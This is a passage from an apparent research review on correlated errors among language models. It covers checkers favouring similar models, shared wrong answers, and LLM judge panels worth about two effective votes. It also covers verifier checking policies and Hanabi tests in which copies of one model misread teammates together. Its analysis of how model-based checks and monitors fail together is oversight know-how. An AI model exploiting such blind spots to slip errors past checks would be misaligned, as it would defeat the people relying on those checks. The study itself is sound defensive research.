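Checkers gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Qwen2.5-72B therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order, and it probably marked far too many answers from both as correct.

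The correlation between a model's CAPA with a checker and the marks that checker gave it was 0.84 on average. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble capable checkers. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 and statistically significant for all nine checkers.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human interviewers to prefer candidates like themselves. Shared errors could produce the whole effect without any such preference. CAPA is high when two models give the same answers, and a checker that gives a wrong answer will naturally mark the same answer as right in another model's work. A better test of preference would use only questions that the checker answers correctly. If it still accepted more wrong answers from similar models than from others, shared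 errors could not be the reason.

These two problems need different remedies. Rewriting every answer in a neutral style before the check might remove a preference for familiar text, but it wouldn't help if the checker would make the same mistake itself. In that case, the checker needs outside information, such as a reference document or the result of running the code.

### Tempting options and letter preferences

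Like CAPA, the chance rates of 12.7% and 33% assume that all wrong options are equally tempting. Test writers usually try to include at least one plausible wrong option. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 70% of the wrong answers, and the other two attract 15% each. Two models whose errors are otherwise unrelated would then give the same wrong answer on 54% of the questions they both miss, not 33%. This could account for much of the 60% on Helm.

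*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports an even higher rate, with models that got a question wrong choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes this to shared misconceptions, often prompted by an attractive wrong option.

One way to correct for tempting wrong options is to measure how often other models choose them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* did this for 38 models, including GPT-5.6 and a version of Grok, on ten test collections. Each model answered every question five times. For each pair, the null model used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match.

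In the CAPA example, at least one of the two models was wrong on 30 questions. If both gave the same wrong answer on six of these, their rate of shared mistakes is 20%. If their errors were independent and the wrong options equally tempting, the expected rate would be 3.7%. If other models gave the same wrong answer on 60% of their joint errors, the expected rate would be 6.7%. Using this higher expected rate lowers the pair's excess agreement from 0.17 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

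The excess in the actual data remained positive, averaging 0.17 for the pairs of models whose writing was most alike and 0.09 for those whose writing was least alike. The study measured this likeness by compressing the models' replies to open-ended prompts, separately and together. Two texts with similar patterns of wording take up less space when compressed together. The study then removed the part of the likeness that came only from how often each character occurred.

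Similarity of meaning did not distinguish the pairs in this way, since the excess was 0.14 both for the pairs whose replies were closest in meaning and for those whose replies were furthest apart. Writing samples might therefore help people choose a checker without a marked test. But the association between difference in writing and shared errors is weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12) when accuracy and similarity of meaning are held constant. The study did not test whether choosing checkers this way catches more errors.

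Models can also agree because they prefer the same answer letter. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave 24 models from ten families 500 multiple-choice questions and moved the right answer through all four positions. The smallest Llama model, Llama-3.2-1B, answered "A" 81% of the time in the original order. It was accurate when the right answer was at A and worse than random guessing when the right answer was at B, C or D.

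If two models each guessed A 81% of the time and spread their other guesses evenly, they would match on about 76% of their joint errors on questions where A was wrong. This agreement would come from their preference for A and have nothing to do with the subject of the questions. Larger models may have much weaker letter preferences. Gemma-2-9B, for instance, was about equally accurate whichever letter was correct.

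Ali studied which questions models get right or wrong together, not how often pairs of models agree. Questions that models miss together could indicate a piece of knowledge the models lack, but the largest pattern beyond overall skill followed the answer letter when the options moved. That pattern also depended heavily on the small Llama model. Most of it disappeared when a question counted as right only if a model answered it correctly with the right option in each of the four positions. The remaining pattern was only marginally significant and depended on a few models, mainly two pairs of near-duplicates, one of which was Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini.

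Even within one model, the way researchers run a test can cause groups of questions to be answered right or wrong together. Ali had small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, answer the same questions many times. When each answer used its own random seed, the starting point for the random numbers that generate text, this pattern did not appear in any of 12 runs. It did appear when all the questions in a pass shared a seed or a set of worked examples. A study that measures errors over repeated runs should therefore give each answer its own seed.

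A null model can directly account for each language model's tendency to choose certain wrong options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* shuffled the wrong answers of GPT-4.1 and a Claude model among the questions, keeping how often each model chose each option. In one comparison, the two models' agreement on errors was not significantly higher than in the shuffled data. That comparison included only 12 joint errors, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

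### Wrong answer keys and hard questions

When the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to make the same mistake. This happens more often with accurate models, which could help explain why their errors look more alike.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and the answer key is wrong for 20 of them. Two models make independent errors and choose evenly among the wrong options. If each has a true error rate of 40%, they give the same answer on 35% of the questions both appear to get wrong, close to the expected 33%. If each has a true error rate of 10%, the figure is 68%, because most of their apparent joint errors come from the 20 questions with a wrong key. CAPA is also higher for the more accurate pair, at 0.14 compared with 0.01, even though neither pair's errors are related.

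*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* tested how much bad answer keys matter for Fermi estimation, which asks for rough values of quantities that are hard to look up, such as how much tea a country drinks in a year. It used 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. None was a frontier model, and the researchers turned off any extended reasoning. Each model answered each of 529 questions about 350 times.

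The study measured errors in powers of ten and averaged them for each model and question. On average, two models' errors correlated at 0.83, partly because the models shared a tendency to overestimate quantities below about a million and underestimate larger ones. Removing the effect of magnitude lowered the correlation to 0.69, or as low as 0.60 with methods that give less weight to extreme cases. Before this correction, the correlation was hardly higher for models of the same family (0.833) than for models of different families (0.825).

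To look for wrong answers in the key, the researchers flagged the 29 questions (5.5%) on which the models largely agreed but differed from the key by a factor of at least about 30. Four of these had a value that could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Removing all 29 changed the models' average shared error per question by only 5.3%, so errors in the key were not the main source of the correlation.

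That conclusion probably doesn't carry over to multiple-choice tests of strong models. The Fermi models were within a factor of about three of the answer key only 12% to 34% of the time, so their real errors outnumbered the errors in the key. A model that gets 95% of a test right makes few real errors, so errors in the key can account for a large share of the remaining 5%.

The same problem arises whenever all models' errors are measured against one uncertain reference. Any peculiarity in the human ratings of the résumés counts as an error for every model that doesn't share it. In forecasting, the reference is the outcome, which may depend partly on luck. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.77 on average. But if something with a 30% chance happens, every well-informed forecaster errs in the same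 direction, and two ideal forecasters would have perfectly correlated errors. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, so luck probably doesn't explain all of the correlation between models, though individual people's forecasts may also contain more random variation, which would make their errors less correlated.

Differences in item difficulty also raise all of these figures, as they did for separately written programs. The null model based on the other 36 models corrects for tempting options, but it uses each model's overall error rate, so it doesn't correct for difficulty. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. Difficulty therefore probably doesn't explain the trend with accuracy, but this finding doesn't show how much of the overall correlation comes from difficulty.

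### Models of 2026

Most of the models that Kim and Goel and their colleagues compared are now old. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured φ for 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper is a preprint by a single author who works at a company.

| Test | Same developer | Different developers |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of easier tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
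| MMLU-Pro (harder) | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Changing developer made little difference. If both models were 80% accurate, the second would also get wrong 62% of the questions the first got wrong at a φ of 0.53, and 57% at a φ of 0.46. Replacing a copy with a different model had a larger effect. In a separate comparison, φ was 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between models of similar accuracy. At 80% accuracy, the second checker would miss 84% of the first one's errors if it were a copy and 54% if it were a different model.

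The format of a test also affects how often models fail together. Chen asked 79 difficult science questions first as multiple choice and then without options. In the multiple-choice version, at least one model got each question right. Without options, there were 10 questions that no model got right, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model can guess correctly by luck, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often a whole group fails. However, a panel of five language models marked the open answers, and errors they shared could have affected the result.

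Automatic marking can also make models appear to share errors. An earlier version of Chen's marking program misread long-winded answers and put one model's accuracy 26 points too low. With such a program, several models that gave correct but wordy answers would appear to fail on the same questions.

Even accurate values of φ for every pair of models do not determine how often three or more fail together. For example, three models might face four equally common kinds of question. All three fail on the first kind, and a different model fails alone on each of the other three. Each model is then wrong half the time, and φ is 0 for every pair, but all three fail together on 25% of questions. If every right answer were wrong and every wrong answer right, each model would still be wrong half the time and φ would still be 0 for every pair, but all three would never fail together.

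In Chen's largest test, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. The count is small, and some of the 17 may reflect a wrong answer key or a marking error rather than a problem that no model could solve. But if the figure is right, checkers chosen from those 67 models would not have produced a correct answer to any of the 17 problems, whichever models were chosen.

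## A panel of nine AI judges

Correlated errors matter in practice when several models vote. Researchers often have a panel of language models, called judges, label or score many items, and then use the majority verdict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel gains from its size. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

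Their task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, the first sentence might be "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" and the second "A musician is entertaining a crowd". People often disagree about such pairs. Kohli used a collection called ChaosNLI, which has labels from 100 people for each pair.

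Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of the collection's three datasets, with equal numbers of items on which people disagreed a little, moderately and a lot. For each item, the label people chose most often counted as correct. Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, use the three labels above. The task in the third, AlphaNLI, is to choose the better of two explanations for a pair of observations.

### Effective votes

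On MNLI, φ averaged 0.391 over the 36 pairs of judges. Two judges from the same family were barely more alike (0.436) than two from different families (0.389). The most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.603.

A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965 converts this average into an effective number of votes. Kish had surveys in mind, where nine people from one household tell a pollster less about a town than nine people from different households. If the errors of k judges all have variance σ² and correlate at φ̄ on average, the variance of the panel's average error is

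(σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ̄).

For n independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄),

which for Kohli's panel is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

As more such judges join the panel, n approaches a limit of 1/φ̄, or about 2.6. Panels of five drawn from the nine had 1.96 effective votes on average, so the other four judges added only 0.22.

This ceiling assumes that new judges are as correlated as the old ones. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 newer judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the same three datasets. The panel was worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes, no more than Kohli got from nine judges. By the formula, the MNLI result implies an average φ of about 0.49, so the newer panel was more correlated than Kohli's.

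The effective number measures how much random variation averaging removes, not how often the majority is right. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges pick the better of two answers. Five small open-weight models together had 2.77 effective votes, and their majority was right 70.5% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 together had 1.41, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time.

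The formula is more directly useful when votes serve as data in a statistical test. If ten judges each vote on 100 items, the votes shouldn't be treated as 1,000 separate observations. Hossain and colleagues ran a test on repeated samples of 100 items from one category. It found a significant difference between good and bad answers in 79% of the samples when they counted every vote separately, but in only 52% when they counted each item once.

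### What independent judges would have scored

To find out how accurate the panel would have been without correlated errors, Kohli simulated nine independent judges with the same individual weaknesses as the real ones:

1. Sort the items into three equal groups by how much the 100 people disagreed about them.
2. For each judge and group, measure how often the judge gives each label when a particular label is right. For example, a judge might answer "contradiction" on a fifth of the items where "neutral" is right.
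3. For each item, draw one label per judge at random from these frequencies, ignoring what the other judges drew.
4. Take the majority's label, compare it with the right one, and repeat the draw 10,000 times.

On MNLI, the simulated panel was right about 94% of the time and the real panel 72.0%. A rough calculation nearly matches the simulated figure. Nine independent judges who were each right 67.5% of the time, the real judges' average, would together be right about 94.5% of the time if their errors were split evenly between the two wrong labels.

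Kohli repeated the test on RewardBench, a set of paired chatbot answers in which one answer is better.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in a thousand. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and that label was wrong on 9.1% of them, or about one in eleven. If the judges had been independent, about one unanimous verdict in 5,000 would have been wrong. No judge gave the right label on 51 items, whereas the simulation predicts fewer than one.

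Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers hardly changed the number of effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered that number to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

### Why an earlier study favoured panels

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found that a panel of three small models agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost. GPT-4 was not on the panel. They asked whether several cheap judges could replace an expensive one, while Kohli asked whether a panel beats its own best member.

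Verga and colleagues reported results for each member of their panel, so Kohli is inaccurate in describing the earlier baseline as the average individual judge. The panel did slightly better than its best member on two of three question sets (0.763 against 0.749 and 0.906 against 0.902) and slightly worse on the third (0.867 against 0.873). These scores measure agreement with people, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

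GPT-4 was also a weaker baseline than its reputation suggested. Telling it not to overthink raised its agreement with people on one dataset from 0.627 to 0.725. The judges in these tests were given a reference answer and only had to decide whether another answer matched it. Mistakes in this task may be more random than mistakes in language inference, which would make voting more useful.

### Weighting the votes

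Kohli tried three alternatives to giving every judge an equal vote. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without knowing any right answers. Accuracy weighting uses right answers on some of the items to give better judges more weight on the rest. The third method also gives less weight to judges whose errors are correlated.

The first two closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one. Accuracy weighting could hardly have done more on MNLI, where the judges' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%. If weights are proportional to accuracy, the four best judges still have less weight than the other five, so weighting can't overturn a 5–4 vote. It can break ties, but only 11 of the 1,000 items were tied.

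Dawid–Skene assumes that judges err independently once the right answer is fixed, so it can count a shared error as evidence that the judges who made it are reliable. On MNLI it did slightly worse than plain majority voting.

The correlation-based method closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Kohli considered it too unstable to include in the 11% figure. No weighting could have helped on the 51 items where no judge voted for the right label.

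Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from a panel worth about 2.2. That is too strong if it means that weighting can't improve accuracy much. Giving all the weight to the best judge would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Kohli identified the best judge on the same items, which slightly overstates its accuracy, but a lead of 6.5 points over 1,000 SNLI items is unlikely to be luck. Anyone with a few hundred labelled items should first check whether one judge is clearly better than the rest.

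Changing the panel's members can also improve its accuracy. Li and colleagues started with their five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them with judges that ranked 15th or lower but overlapped less with the others. On each of four datasets, they found replacements that raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They chose the replacements using the same items they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be smaller on new items.

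### Difficult items and disputed labels

Kohli grouped MNLI items by how much people disagreed about them, and attributes only 6.8% of the gap to item difficulty with three groups, or 13.5% with ten. The judges clearly shared errors beyond what human disagreement predicts. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar human disagreement, the average φ fell from 0.391 to 0.060.

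However, the items people disagree on are not necessarily the ones that are hard for language models. Most models might still get wrong an item that is obvious to anyone who can picture a room. On MNLI, disagreement among the judges correlated only weakly with disagreement among people, at 0.30. If some items in a group are much harder for models than others, the judges' errors will coincide for the same reason that those of separately written programs do. The simulation leaves out this variation, so its effect is counted in the part of the gap that Kohli does not attribute to difficulty.

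Hossain and colleagues instead measured difficulty by how hard each item was for a group of small open-weight judges. When they adjusted for this, the average correlation among six frontier judges went from 0.465 to 0.467 on one test and from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. Difficulty therefore seems not to explain the correlation, but the adjustment could have missed most of its effect. On the first test, the small judges' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the frontier judges' errors, so what is hard for a small model may be a poor guide to what is hard for a frontier model.

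The label counted as right is open to dispute on many items. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and on 22 the winning label got less than half of the human votes. Suppose that, of 100 people, 49 choose "neutral", 47 "contradiction" and 4 "entailment". If all nine judges answer "contradiction", all nine are counted as wrong, although nearly half of the people gave the same answer.

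For this reason, the 94% prediction is probably too high even for independent judges. Nine people drawn at random would pick "neutral" on that item only about half the time. The simulation gives a judge the same chance of being right on every item in a group that shares a correct label, so it treats an almost evenly split item as no harder than a less disputed one in that group. Some of the 22-point gap would therefore remain even for a panel of independent people.

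Disputed labels can't explain all of the correlation, though. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes.

One way around the problem is to compare the panel with all 100 human labels instead of only the most common one. Li and colleagues compared their 32 judges' vote shares with the shares among people. The judges matched the human shares about as closely as 2.3 randomly drawn people would on MNLI, and 3.8 on SNLI.

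### A different kind of judge

A judge that works differently from a language model might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* using Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that gives a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. They compared it with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on tasks such as rating the grammar of a learner's essay.

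They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven tests, 84 in all. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. The expected rate if errors were independent was 50.3%, estimated from how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same question and human label. The language models also repeated 86.5% of the most confident errors made by a second model of this kind, Perplexity's Decider, against 47.9% expected.

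These models may be less different than they look. The Decider is a further-trained version of a language model, and its training code used a model from the same family as GPT-5.6 Luna to label some of the examples. TypeSafe does not disclose how it trained Jev. Disputed labels also matter, since on tests with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed.

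Jev is far cheaper than the language models, so an obvious approach is to have it answer everything first and send only its uncertain cases to a language model. This arrangement, called a cascade, often saved money but added little accuracy. Jev's confident errors never reach the second judge, which would have repeated most of them anyway. Even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the best cut-off for each test in hindsight, cascades that began with Jev were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

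### Which votes to check

With a panel, the natural equivalent is to send close votes to an outside verifier and accept clear majorities. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) used a mathematical model, with no real AI systems, to work out when this is the right choice. Nine workers each vote yes or no. Normally each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. In 10% of cases, a shared failure, such as a misleading document they have all read, makes each worker much more likely to be wrong. The verifier replaces the majority's verdict with its own, which is wrong 2% of the time with or without a shared failure.

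Suppose workers are wrong 80% of the time during a shared failure. Without a verifier, the final verdict is wrong in 11.57% of cases. Checking every 5–4 and 6–3 vote, about a quarter of all cases, lowers this to 7.93%. Checking the same number of cases at random lowers it only to 9.06%.

If workers are instead wrong 90% of the time during a shared failure, random checking becomes the better method. It leaves 9.41% of verdicts wrong, compared with 9.98% for checking close votes. The figures below, calculated from the model's assumptions, show why. They give the chance that the majority is wrong for each split of the vote.

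| Vote | Workers 80% wrong in a shared failure | Workers 90% wrong in a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6–3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7–2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 8–1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9–0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

When the shared failure is severe, it usually produces a large majority for the wrong answer, so a 6–3 vote is a fairly good sign that no shared failure has occurred, and a unanimous vote is the most suspicious. The best policy is to check unanimous votes first and 5–4 votes next, which lowers the error to 6.73% for the same number of checks.

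Kohli's panel did not show this pattern. On MNLI, its majority was wrong on 9.1% of unanimous votes, 21.3% of 8–1 votes, 35.4% of 6–3 votes and 53.4% of 5–4 votes. Close votes therefore most needed a check, but some were probably close because the right label was disputed, and a verifier might do no better on those.

The benefit of a check also depends on whether the verifier is exposed to the same failure as the workers. In the 80% case, suppose the verifier is always wrong when the workers share a failure, perhaps because it relies on the same misleading document. Checking every case then leaves 11.80% of verdicts wrong, slightly more than with no checking. Checking only the 5–4 votes lowers the error slightly, to 10.39%. Krishnamaneni and Kurni recommend sampling votes at each margin and using trusted labels to measure how often the majority and the verifier are wrong.

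## Copies of one model reading the same teammate in Hanabi

Shared errors also matter in teams that never vote, where each member acts on its own reading of a situation. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) used the card game Hanabi to measure how well extra copies of one language model protect a team.

In Hanabi, two to five players work together to build a stack of cards from 1 to 5 in each of five colours. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, a player points out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or rank, which uses one of the team's eight tokens. The team can regain tokens by discarding. A team normally has three lives and loses one each time someone plays a card that doesn't fit. It scores zero if it loses them all. Otherwise it scores one point for each card in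 the stacks, up to 25.

A team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify every card it needs. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains that players therefore also consider why a teammate chose a hint, and that experienced players agree on conventions for this. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, the best language models scored about 15 points, while human experts scored more than 20.

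### One hint with two meanings

Beaumaster and Schrater gave each of four simulated players one of two hidden conventions:

| Convention | Colour hint | Rank hint |
|---|---|---|
| A | Play the newest card it points to | Keep these cards |
| B | Keep these cards | Play the newest card it points to |

A player giving a hint has to use the receiver's convention. Suppose Mia follows convention A and holds the last red 4, her only red card, which the team will need later. Tom wants her to keep it, but he thinks she follows B, so he gives her a colour hint. She plays the card too early, and the team loses both a life and the card. A teammate who reads Mia correctly and has a turn before Tom can save the card with a rank hint, but nobody will give that hint if all three teammates misread her in the same way.

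The language models named each player's convention but did not play the game. They worked from a description of both conventions and the public record of the first two rounds of 250 games, and each model did this four times per game. Beaumaster and Schrater then gave these answers to the simulated players and compared the results with those of two other teams. One team gave only hints that were safe under either convention and scored 11.1 to 13.2 points across the settings. The other knew every player's convention and scored 18.3 to 20.0.

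### The effective number of observers

If one observer misreads a teammate with probability q, then n independent observers all misread that teammate with probability qⁿ. The effective number of observers is the value of n that gives the joint failure rate the team actually had:

effective number = ln P(all wrong) / ln P(one wrong).

GPT-5.4-mini misread 32.4% of the teammates who had received a hint, and all three copies misread 15.8% of them. The effective number of copies is ln 0.158 / ln 0.324 = 1.64. It would be 3 if the copies erred independently and 1 if they always erred together. This number measures how often every copy in a team is wrong, while the Kish measure in the previous section measures how much random variation a panel averages out.

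The table covers teammates who had received a hint, since only their responses to hints gave any evidence of their convention.

| Three copies of | One observer wrong | All three wrong | All wrong if independent | Effective observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.4% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% | 1.31 |
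| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.5% | 9.0% | 0.15% | 1.11 |

A single observer's error rate fell by almost two thirds from the weakest model to the strongest, while the chance that all three observers were wrong fell by less than half. Joint failures fell by 6.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2). If the errors had been independent, joint failures would have become more than 20 times rarer.

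A made-up example shows how a model can become more accurate while its copies become less useful as checks. Suppose a model always misreads 10% of teammates, guesses with even odds on another 40% and reads the rest correctly. One copy is wrong 30% of the time. Three copies are all wrong 15% of the time, on the 10% they always misread plus an eighth of the 40%. A better model reads the uncertain 40% correctly but still misreads the first 10%. One copy is now wrong only 10% of the time, but so are all three together, so the second and third copies add nothing. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs, the rate of joint failure depends on how unevenly errors are spread across cases.

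The models' repeated answers fit this account. When GPT-5.4-mini misread a hinted teammate in one answer, it also did so in all three of its other answers 41% of the time. For Opus 5.5, this happened 78% of the time.

About a quarter of the teammates received no hint in the first two rounds, so the record contained no evidence of which convention they followed. For these teammates, the models mostly answered "A", the convention listed first in the prompt. Opus gave this answer 89% of the time and was right about half the time. Three independent random guesses would all be wrong for an eighth of these teammates, but the three Opus copies were all wrong for more than a third. When these teammates are included, the joint failure rate is nearly the same for GPT-5.4-mini (17.8%) and Opus (16.2%).

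*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports a similar limit for much larger teams making Fermi estimates. By the Kish measure, 30 copies of a model were worth about 1.1 independent estimates, and the average of their answers typically had only 1.7% less error than a single copy's answer. Most of the error was common to all the copies, so averaging could not remove it. The rest was almost uncorrelated between copies and averaged out as expected. Making the models' answers more random changed the team's error by about 1% at most.

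### Different models, more reasoning and swapped labels

Beaumaster and Schrater also formed teams in which each observer used a different model. With the four Claude models, a single observer misread 17.4% of hinted teammates on average, compared with 11.5% for Opus alone. Yet all three observers in a team misread the same teammate only 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for three copies of Opus. The mixed team's joint failure rate was what 1.48 independent observers would produce. A team of three Claude models and GPT-5.4-mini also had a joint failure rate of 7.5%, although its average observer was even less accurate.

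A mixed team cannot fail together more often than the geometric mean of the rates for copies of each member, which was 10.3% for the Claude models. That bound doesn't guarantee an advantage over copies of the best model. The advantage over copies of Opus was small, about 11 of roughly 750 hinted teammates, and it came with more individual misreadings. Mixing models had a similarly limited benefit in the Fermi study, where five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error together than teams of their own copies, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

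More reasoning did not help Opus with hinted teammates. Beaumaster and Schrater ran it on 125 of the games at maximum reasoning effort, which produced 13 times as much text per answer. It was right 86.9% of the time at either setting, and three copies were worth 1.10 observers at maximum effort, down from 1.11. Maximum effort did make it answer "A" less often when there was no evidence, in 69% of cases, down from 89%.

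Another test swapped the definitions of the two conventions but kept their labels. For players without a hint, the models mostly still defaulted to the label "A", whichever convention it stood for, much like the letter preferences on multiple-choice tests. For hinted teammates, three copies were still worth only 1.08 to 1.51 observers. Giving half of a team's copies the swapped definitions removed the shared default. But in all 12 comparisons the teams still did worse than they would have with independent errors, although only three of the differences were statistically significant.

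Given these tests, the order of the labels and too little reasoning probably do not explain most of the shared misreadings. However, all the observers read the same record, and their prompts had much the same wording. Copies that each saw different evidence might do better.

### Difficult teammates and a model's own blind spots

Some teammates are hard for any model to read because their first few moves fit both conventions. To separate this difficulty from errors particular to one model, Beaumaster and Schrater used an item-response model, a method from educational testing. It gives each model m an ability aₘ and each teammate t a difficulty dₜ. In its simplest form, the chance of a misreading is

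P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^(aₘ − dₜ)).

The method treats errors as independent once ability and difficulty are fixed. Fitting it to the answers of all five models therefore estimates how often three copies would fail together if only ability and difficulty connected their errors.

Over all teammates, including those without a hint, three Opus copies were all wrong 18.6 times as often as independent observers would have been. The item-response model, which accounts for difficulty and ability, predicted 11.2 times as often, so the actual rate was 1.66 times the prediction. This ratio was 1.37 for Sonnet 5.5, 1.19 for Sonnet 4.5, and about 1 for Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini. Most of the coincidence therefore came from shared difficulty, and the part specific to one model was larger for more accurate models. A stronger model would show such an excess if, for example, it always misread some teammates that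 weaker models misread only sometimes.

How many of the models' coinciding errors researchers attribute to question difficulty depends on which models they use to estimate that difficulty. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) applied an item-response model to the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Allowing for difficulty greatly reduced the correlations between models' errors and made some slightly negative. That could mean that the models share few errors beyond those that come from finding the same questions hard. But if most of the models make the same mistake on a question, the method will classify the question as difficult, even if a different kind of model would find it easy.

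Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 40 random forests, a type of program, which predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. When they estimated difficulty from the random forests alone, the programs' errors looked unrelated. The correlation between the random forests appeared once they added other types of program and some simulated ones with independent errors. They prove that any pattern of agreement can look like independence if the null model is flexible enough.

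The Hanabi analysis used only five models, four of them from Anthropic, so some of what it counts as difficulty may be a habit the Claude models share. This would probably make the part specific to a model look too small, so it is unlikely to have created the excess for Opus. Beaumaster and Schrater got similar results when they left out one model at a time. But their estimate of how hard a teammate is to read applies to these five models and may not hold for a person or a model trained in another way.

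### When shared errors help

Shared errors aren't always harmful. Suppose a team relies on two beliefs, each right 80% of the time. The effect of sharing depends on which combination of errors makes the team fail:

| The team fails if | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both beliefs are wrong | 4% | 20% |
| Either belief is wrong | 36% | 20% |

When two people proofread the same contract, a mistake gets through only if both miss it. A trip, by contrast, is spoiled if either the flight or the hotel is booked for the wrong date. If one person books both and misremembers the date, both bookings are wrong, but one wrong booking would have spoiled the trip anyway. If errors are only partly shared, the failure rates fall between those for independent and fully shared errors. With φ at 0.4, for example, the rate is 10.4% when failure takes two errors and 29.6% when it takes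 only one.

More generally, shared errors make both double errors and error-free cases more common. They therefore hurt when a second error does more damage than the first, and help when it adds little damage.

Hanabi mostly belongs to the first kind. Beaumaster and Schrater used simulations to compare teams whose readings were equally accurate. With two or more lives, teams whose observers all held the same reading of a teammate lost 28% to 36% more of that teammate's critical cards than teams whose observers erred independently. With one life, sharing a reading had almost no effect, because a single misplayed card ends the game and shared errors affect fewer different teammates, which roughly offset the loss of protection.

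A team therefore can't decide whether to act on its readings from its average accuracy alone. With five lives, accuracy had to exceed 62% for acting on readings to be better than ignoring the conventions if observers' errors were independent, and 73% if every observer held the same reading. A single Haiku 4.5 answer was correct for 67.7% of teammates. When every observer relied on that same answer, the team did worse than one that gave only safe hints.

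In another experiment, a coordinator had to infer hidden rules that determined which tasks suited each of 12 workers. Sonnet 5.5 got only 49.6% of the rules right, below the 65.5% to 77.9% it would have needed to break even if its errors were independent. Acting on its answers still helped at every penalty level Beaumaster and Schrater tested, mainly because only 1% of its mistakes were the kind that incurred the penalty.

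### People who misread the same things

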